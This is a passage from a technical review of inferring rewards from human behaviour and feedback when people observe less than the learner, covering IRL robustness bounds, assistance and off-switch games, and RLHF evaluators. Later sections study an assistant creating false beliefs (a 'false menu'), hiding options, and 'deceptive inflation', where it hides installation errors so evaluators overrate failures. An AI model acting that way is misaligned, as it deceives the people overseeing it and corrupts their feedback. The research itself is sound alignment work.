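Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. Their learner infers the reward parameters θ by picking the value that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model of the demonstrator. For any dataset of continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who differs from that model by as little as they like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. This demonstrator overvalues tiny intervals around exactly the actions in the dataset, and they argue that real biases are unlikely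 to line up with the data in this way.

Their positive result limits the average squared error:

average of (θ_inferred − θ_true)² ≤ 2D/c

D is the model error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the demonstrator's actions, of ln(true probability / probability in the learner's model), calculated at the true θ. The number c is the minimum curvature of an action's log-probability as a function of θ.

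With plenty of data, the learner's model at the true θ fits worse than a perfect model by D, and no θ can fit better than a perfect model. The inferred θ therefore improves on the true θ by at most D. If the curve is sharp, two values of θ that fit almost equally well must be close together, which limits how far the inferred θ can be from the true one.

The curve must also have a single peak. Hong and colleagues show that this can fail in a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that only one θ fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that two rewards can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of results are compatible because the assumption of a unique reward excludes the strange alternatives that the pessimistic proofs rely on.

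The bound can be very loose. Hong and colleagues show that D is at most 2|A|R_max Δ/(1 − γ)² when the demonstrator has mistaken beliefs about the transition probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and Δ the size of the mistake. In their gridworlds, with five actions, rewards up to 4 and γ = 0.98, a mistake of 0.01 gives a bound of 1,000. The squared error in θ can't exceed 9 there, so the bound doesn't narrow the range of possible errors.

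Their experiments are more reassuring, because small differences between real and assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward in every test. In three gridworlds, the learner inferred how much a demonstrator valued a goal beyond some lava when a closer, safer waypoint was also available. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, and others gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the physics or had practised too little.

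Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. They then gradually changed the learner's model from a near-optimal player into this network, and the error in the inferred position shrank. This is good evidence that better models help when a single number is unknown, but each step was designed to bring the learner's model closer to the correct one. The learner's record included everything the demonstrators saw.

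### A nearly correct model of a driver

Private observation can badly distort the inferred reward even when the conditions for the bound hold. Suppose the learner knows that the braking penalty is 3 and σ = 1, and knows how often pedestrians are present. It must infer only the collision penalty, whose true value is 20. The driver sees every pedestrian and brakes only for them, but the learner assumes that the driver guesses whether one is there.

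| | Beside a van | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pedestrian | 30% | 2% |
| How often the driver brakes | 30% | 2% |
| Braking predicted by the learner's model with the true penalty | 95% | 7% |
| Model error, D | 1.54 | 0.026 |
| Collision penalty inferred from these passes alone | 7.2 | −45 |

Away from vans, the learner's model is nearly right about how often the driver brakes, but the learner concludes that the driver would enjoy hitting someone. In its model, the collision penalty hardly affects braking because the chance of a pedestrian is 2%, so explaining even a small difference in braking takes a huge change in the penalty. The theorem holds here, but c is about 0.000008, so it allows an error of up to 81, and the actual error is 65. Beside vans, the model error is 60 times as large, but the reward error is much smaller.

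### What the error costs

How much harm a wrong reward does depends on what it is used for. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to measure this. For each decision the learner could make, they calculate the largest loss under any reward that fits the data, then choose the decision with the smallest such loss.

The five drivers from the earlier section behave identically, although their collision penalties range from 27 to 1,090 when the penalty for braking is 1. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of their behaviour on the same street. But it matters for the car that puts the chance of a hazard at 0.5%. Depending on which reward is correct, driving on could be up to 4.45 units worse than braking, or braking up to 0.87 units worse than driving on. If the car must pick one action, it should brake and accept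 a possible loss of 0.87. At a 5% chance of a hazard, braking is better under all five rewards, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the choice.

This protects against ambiguity only if the true reward is among the candidates. A learner with the wrong model of what the driver saw may have excluded the true reward, as the learner that inferred −45 did.

### The smallest correction that makes experts look right

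Measuring how much information a recording lacks would help analysts judge when to worry. Benac and colleagues, who gave the blood-pressure example, developed minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning to do this. The method assumes that the experts acted near-optimally and looks for the smallest correction that makes their actions appear near-optimal.

The learner first fits an ordinary reward r̄(x,a) to the recorded states x and actions a. It then freezes that reward and gives each trajectory n its own correction:

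r_n(x,a) = r̄(x,a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_{n,k,a}

Each κ is a bell-shaped bump of height 1, centred on a point μ_k in the space of recorded states. z_{n,k,a} is a bonus or penalty for taking action a near that point in trajectory n. The learner chooses these numbers to make the recorded actions probable while penalizing large values. The measure of missing information is the sum of the absolute values of z_{n,k,a}, averaged over trajectories.

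Four choices in the method keep this measure meaningful. Freezing the shared reward prevents the learner from improving its fit by changing what all the experts want. The bumps have a fixed height because otherwise the learner could make the corrections arbitrarily small by making the bumps taller. Each correction counts once per trajectory because a single hidden fact can explain many decisions. The size of the corrections also depends on how much noise is assumed in the experts' choices, so Benac and colleagues keep that noise level constant across comparisons.

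The method was tested on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and real records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. Accuracy is how often the model's choice matches the expert's. For navigation, the table includes only the places where the right move depends on hidden information.

| Task and what the learner sees | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after | Size of correction |
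|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision, one hidden bit | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions, one hidden bit | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two decisions, two hidden bits | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all features except one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
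| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

In the navigation tasks, the learner sees only the agent's position, while a hidden bit determines whether the agent should go left or right. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning was almost perfect away from the points where the agent chooses a direction, and the corrections were concentrated near those points. The corrections also sorted the trajectories into the right number of groups, two for one hidden bit and four for two hidden bits.

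The size of the corrections depends on more than the number of hidden bits. In both of the two-decision tasks, every trajectory needs correcting at two places, but a single hidden bit may need a smaller correction because one broad region of added reward can favour going left at both. The network that estimates long-run values also receives all the corrections at once, so it might use the first correction to get the second decision right without a matching change in reward. Benac and colleagues warn that the size is meaningful only if the network's values stay consistent with the rewards, but their results tables don't report how consistent they were.

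The cancer simulator requires a decision about chemotherapy each month for up to 30 months. The corrections grew as Benac and colleagues hid more of the patient's state. They were largest around the months when the uncorrected model did worst, which included months 3, 9 and 22 in the case where the learner saw only the time. The size of the corrections could help an analyst choose which decisions to ask the doctors about.

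The intensive-care data cover 1,684 stays, in which clinicians chose each hour between no treatment, a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, and the drug and fluid together. Adding weak predictors hardly changed the correction, but adding all the recorded features cut it by more than half. The measure therefore responds to information that matters for the decision, not just to the number of columns in the data.

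### Missing information or different preferences

The rise in accuracy from 63% to 89% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the learner fits each stay's correction to the decisions in that same stay. With 30 bumps and four actions, each correction has 120 adjustable numbers, while a stay averages about 59 decisions. The size penalty keeps many of these numbers near zero, but a model this flexible could also fit arbitrary decisions. Benac and colleagues compare their result with 50–60% for earlier methods on the same task, but those methods presumably had no correction for each patient.

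A larger difficulty is that the method corrects for missing information by changing the reward, so differences in preference can look like missing information. Suppose half of the doctors prefer fluid and half prefer the drug for identical patients. The method would add a bonus for fluid in some stays and for the drug in others, which would indicate missing information even though the record was complete. The navigation tests can't rule this out, because their hidden bit determines which exit earns the reward. The same trajectories could come from two groups of agents who have the same information as the learner but want different exits.

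Benac and colleagues' measure would also count doctors' mistakes as missing information. They describe it as the least information that must be missing if the experts acted optimally. If the experts didn't, the true amount could be smaller, or even zero.

The best evidence for their interpretation is the fall from 13.7 to 5.6 as the learner received more clinical features. Different habits among doctors wouldn't by themselves produce that fall, so much of the larger figure probably reflects information about patients. The remaining 5.6 could come from what doctors saw at the bedside, from their habits or from their mistakes. Benac and colleagues used one set of demonstrations for each experiment and gave no error bars, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary in new data.

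Even a perfect measure of missing information would not show how distorted the reward is. In the driving example, the frozen reward already includes the false credit for vans, and the corrections explain only the braking that is left over. As pedestrians become more common beside vans, the false credit grows, but the frozen reward makes fewer mistakes:

| Chance of a pedestrian beside a van | False credit for braking beside vans | Passes beside vans that the frozen reward predicts wrongly |
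|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 80% | 5.3 | 20% |
| 95% | 6.8 | 5% |
| 100% | No upper limit | 0% |

In the last row, nothing is left to correct, so the method would detect no missing information beside vans, even though the learned reward would still make a car brake for every van in an empty depot.

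## Private knowledge of the world and private knowledge of one's own preferences

A passenger in an automated taxi refuses to take the motorway. She may have heard that it is closed, or she may dislike motorways. If it is closed, other passengers should avoid it today too, and she will be happy to use it once it reopens. If she dislikes motorways, her refusal is not evidence that the road is closed, but the taxi should avoid motorways whenever it carries her.

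If the learner mistakes the passenger's knowledge that the motorway is closed for a dislike of motorways, it will take her the slow way for months and drive the next passenger to a closed road. If she does dislike motorways and the learner infers a closure, it will divert everybody today and put her on the motorway tomorrow. As the impossibility proofs imply, the learner can't tell from her refusal alone whether her private knowledge is about the road or her own preferences. It needs something that would change her behaviour under one explanation but not the other.

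### Telling the passenger that the road is clear

Suppose the learner considers the two explanations equally likely, and the taxi tells the passenger that the motorway is open. Of the passengers who dislike motorways, 90% still refuse. Of those who feared a closure, 10% do. If she refuses again, then

P(dislike | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If she accepts, the probability of dislike falls to 10%. The test works because the message changes what she believes about the road without changing what she likes.

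The test works less well if the passenger doesn't trust the taxi. If half of the passengers who feared a closure still refuse after the taxi says the road is open, a second refusal raises the probability that she dislikes the road to only 64%. She may also have a temporary reason that the message doesn't address, such as fog. And the taxi can run the test honestly only if it knows that the road is open.

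A learner that doesn't know whether a passenger refused because of a closure or out of dislike can compare refusals across people and days. Refusals from several passengers on the same day suggest a closure, just as several drivers slowing independently suggest a hidden pedestrian. Two refusals from the same passenger a month apart suggest dislike.

### Private and common values in auctions

Economists who study auctions have the same problem, because a low bid can come from a bidder who doesn't much want the object or from one who has seen discouraging evidence about it. The first explanation fits an auction with private values, where each bidder knows what the object is worth to them and learning what the other bidders know would not change that. Someone buying a painting to hang at home comes close to this. The second fits an auction with common values, where the object is worth the same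 to everyone but each bidder has only a private estimate of that worth. The usual example is drilling rights, because the oil will fetch the same price whoever extracts it.

An analyst can't tell from bids alone whether bidders have private knowledge about the object or private tastes for it. Laffont and Vuong (1996) observed in *Structural Analysis of Auction Data* that for any model with common values, a model with private values predicts the same bids. To build it, the analyst takes what each bidder expects the object to be worth if their bid only just wins, and treats that number as how much the bidder personally values the object.

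The relabelling stops working when the number of bidders changes, because of the winner's curse. With common values, the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the value, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of rivals. Suppose estimates of an oil tract are wrong by up to £3 million in either direction, with every error equally likely, and the firms have no other information. A firm estimates the tract at £10 million. If it only just outbids two rivals, it should expect the tract to be worth £9 million. If it only just outbids five, it should expect £8 million. By contrast, a collector who values a painting at £10 million does so however many others are bidding.

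Haile, Hong and Shum (2003) based a test on this difference. They infer from the bids what each bidder expected the object to be worth if their bid only just won, then check whether that figure falls as the number of bidders rises. The test assumes that each bidder bids optimally against the others. It also requires the number of bidders to vary for reasons unrelated to the object, since extra firms bidding on the most promising tracts could hide the fall. For oil, the analyst can also look up what the tract eventually yielded as a further check.

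Likewise, other people's information should change the taxi passenger's mind only if her reason for refusing the motorway concerns the road. If she sees a steady stream of cars joining the motorway and still refuses, the taxi has evidence that she dislikes it, without having told her anything.

### When only the reward is private

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act together and both earn the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version in which the only private information is a parameter θ that determines this function. Both the person and the machine observe the true state and each other's actions. The machine can then act optimally by tracking the state and its belief about θ, and finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single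 POMDP.

Because the person also benefits from what the machine learns, she may act differently than she would alone. In one published example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. Alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would take this as a preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. A learner that assumes people always act efficiently doesn't allow for such teaching.

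This model cannot represent a passenger who knows about a closure that the machine doesn't. It assumes both see the state, so the machine can treat her refusal only as evidence about θ.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the case in which each side sees a different part of the world. It adds a joint observation function to the model, O(o_H, o_A | s', a_H, a_A), which gives the probability that the person observes o_H and the assistant observes o_A after their actions. The refusal now depends on both θ and what the passenger has observed, so the assistant has to infer the two together. In the worst case, the best pair of policies is far harder to compute.

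### Deferring when each side knows something

*Deferring*, or letting the person decide, is easy to justify when only her preferences are private. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Suppose an action is worth 4 to half of all people and −6 to the rest. Acting is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2 on average, because the person allows the action only if she wants it.

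*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this argument can fail when the robot also knows something the person doesn't. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each. Not running it is worth 0.

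| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Person has the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with the old version expects −1 from running the code and refuses, while a person with the new version expects 2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is new, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

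The person and the assistant could do better still if the assistant could say which code it had. The person could then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if the assistant knows everything relevant that the person knows.

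Between those extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. These results assume a single decision, a shared payoff and no penalty for asking. A designer who doubts that the assistant shares the person's goals might reasonably accept the lower payoff to have it always ask.

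The example also changes what a refusal means. In the original game, a person who switches the robot off reveals that she doesn't want the action, whereas in the file game her refusal reveals that she has the old operating system. An assistant that updated its estimate of her preferences instead would conclude that she dislikes deleting files.

### Asking with a false menu

A choice reveals a preference only between the options the person thinks she has. Emmons and colleagues describe someone choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. She cares a great deal about whether a computer is built around GPUs or CPUs, and slightly about which company made the CPUs. If both computers are built around CPUs, her choice reveals only her slight preference between manufacturers.

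An assistant that will later have to choose for her would benefit from knowing the strong one. If she picks whichever computer she likes better, the assistant's best policy in the model is to make one of the two appear to have graphics chips and see what she does. This gives her a false belief, but the assistant can still learn her true preference from the choice because it knows what she thought she was choosing. The taxi could likewise run the motorway test by claiming that the road was clear without knowing whether it was.

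Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need this trick if it and the person can exchange messages freely. They expect the incentive to persist in practice, because messages take time and people misunderstand them. Still, the proof gives designers an alternative to a false menu, which is to make it easy for people to state their preferences.

The assistant may also hide things for the person's benefit. In another of their examples, someone wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant knows which of the ten versions will work with her other software, and it can't tell her, so it removes the others from the list. She chooses from what remains and gets one that works. However, a second learner that studied her choices and assumed she had seen the whole list could infer that she disliked the missing versions.

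### Evaluators who see less than the system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours, and the learner infers a reward function from their choices and trains a system to maximise it. These people often see less than the system does. For example, someone comparing two of a chatbot's answers may not see the web pages the chatbot read.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who chooses by softmax between believed returns. Let s now be a whole sequence of states, G(s) the total reward it earns, and B(s|o) the probability that the evaluator gives to that sequence after observing o. The believed return is

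Σ_s B(s|o) G(s)

A learner that ignores the difference between the evaluator's estimate of the return and the actual return will train the system to look good. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs CUDA and can hide any error messages. A failed installation with hidden errors leaves an empty log. If the evaluator usually takes an empty log to mean that the assistant never tried, hiding errors earns better ratings than showing them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which means increasing the evaluator's overestimate of the result in order to score better. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the system sacrifices real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating the result. An assistant might fill the log with detail the evaluator doesn't want, because a sceptical evaluator would otherwise assume it had done nothing.

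Suppose each state always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is not the best one, and the best one doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best provably shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The obvious remedy is to model the evaluator's beliefs, as the POMDP methods do for a demonstrator. This helps, but it doesn't always identify the reward, even when the learner knows B exactly. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had chosen to hide errors. The evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that it had. These invented values show what the feedback leaves open:

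| | Errors left visible | Errors hidden | Believed return after seeing a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value of a success | 5 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Alternative that fits equally well | 1 | 40 | 4.9 |

The evaluator's choices depend only on the last column, so no number of comparisons can rule out the alternative. A system trained on that alternative would have a strong incentive to hide errors on every attempt.

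In general, B turns actual returns into believed ones, and it erases some differences on the way. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines G up to a constant and the set

ker B ∩ im Γ

Here ker B contains every change to the returns that leaves all believed returns the same, and im Γ contains the returns that some reward function on individual states could produce. The remaining ambiguity can change which policy is best, so it is worse than the ordinary ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

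Sometimes nothing is left in the set. In the example with the overfull log, no sum of rewards for individual states can produce the changes that B erases, so the feedback identifies the returns.

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner with simulated evaluators in four versions of these examples. The learner that ignored the evaluator's beliefs never found the best policy. The learner that knew those beliefs found it in three versions but still hid errors in the fourth. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because in theory the feedback in that version was not enough to determine the answer.

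They also prove that when the ambiguity vanishes, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But the bound becomes very loose when B almost erases a difference. If the evaluator in the table could barely tell the two kinds of success apart, a small mistake about her beliefs could still greatly change the inferred value of hiding errors.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

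Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an evaluator's beliefs by a short list of features, because nobody forms a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced a log. An evaluator judging computer code might care whether it has a security vulnerability, has syntax errors, is simple, and does what it should. The rating is the sum of the features' values, each multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes that feature is present.

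In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her ratings contain no information about how bad she thinks one is. A reward function that favours vulnerabilities therefore fits her ratings as well as the true one does.

Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that she notices, solves the problem. Suppose working code is worth 5 to her and a vulnerability −20, and that this piece and the one that fooled her are otherwise the same. She rates the new piece −15 and the other 5. A learner that correctly models what she noticed subtracts the 5 for working code from −15 and gets the true penalty, −20. A learner that assumes she noticed both vulnerabilities has to fit a single penalty to two different ratings, and its best fit is −10, half the true value.

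Correctly inferring a person's values from her feedback depends on knowing what she missed. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that the learner can use a different model of her beliefs, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity under this broader model, the inferred values are right. However, a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the learner can't broaden it indefinitely. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models but don't test the idea.

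Evaluators also have beliefs about the system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who trusts the car to drive well may prefer the cliff road, and someone who doesn't may prefer the inland road, even if they care equally about time and safety. A learner that ignores these beliefs will infer that the person who prefers the inland road cares more about safety.

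To test whether such beliefs affect real ratings, they showed people pairs of videos of a simulated car driving legally, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the third, and the analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that beliefs about the car affect ratings, but weak evidence of how large the effect is.

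In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues then varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the evaluator thought it did. When the agent never moved at random, a policy trained on ratings from an evaluator who knew this scored 7.92, compared with 3.47 when the evaluator expected random moves half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the policy scored −7.36 with an accurate evaluator and −8.45 with one who expected no random moves. Accurate beliefs did best at three of the four noise levels. At the 10% level, ratings from an evaluator who expected no random moves did better.

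They recommend showing evaluators representative samples of the current system's behavior before asking for ratings. This resembles telling the passenger that the road is clear. An evaluator who distrusted the car should change her ratings after watching it drive well, while one who dislikes speed should not. As with the passenger, the method depends on the information being true, since a developer could select clips to push ratings in whatever direction it wanted.

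The learner may also have to form its own beliefs about a hidden state, such as what a user intends. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats RLHF as a POMDP for this reason. Its method reconstructs a belief at each step of the recorded behaviour and learns the reward from comparisons between these beliefs, which lets the learner distinguish histories that end in the same observation. But the learner has to estimate the POMDP from data, and an error in that estimate affects each comparison differently, depending on the preceding history. Such errors need not average out with more comparisons.
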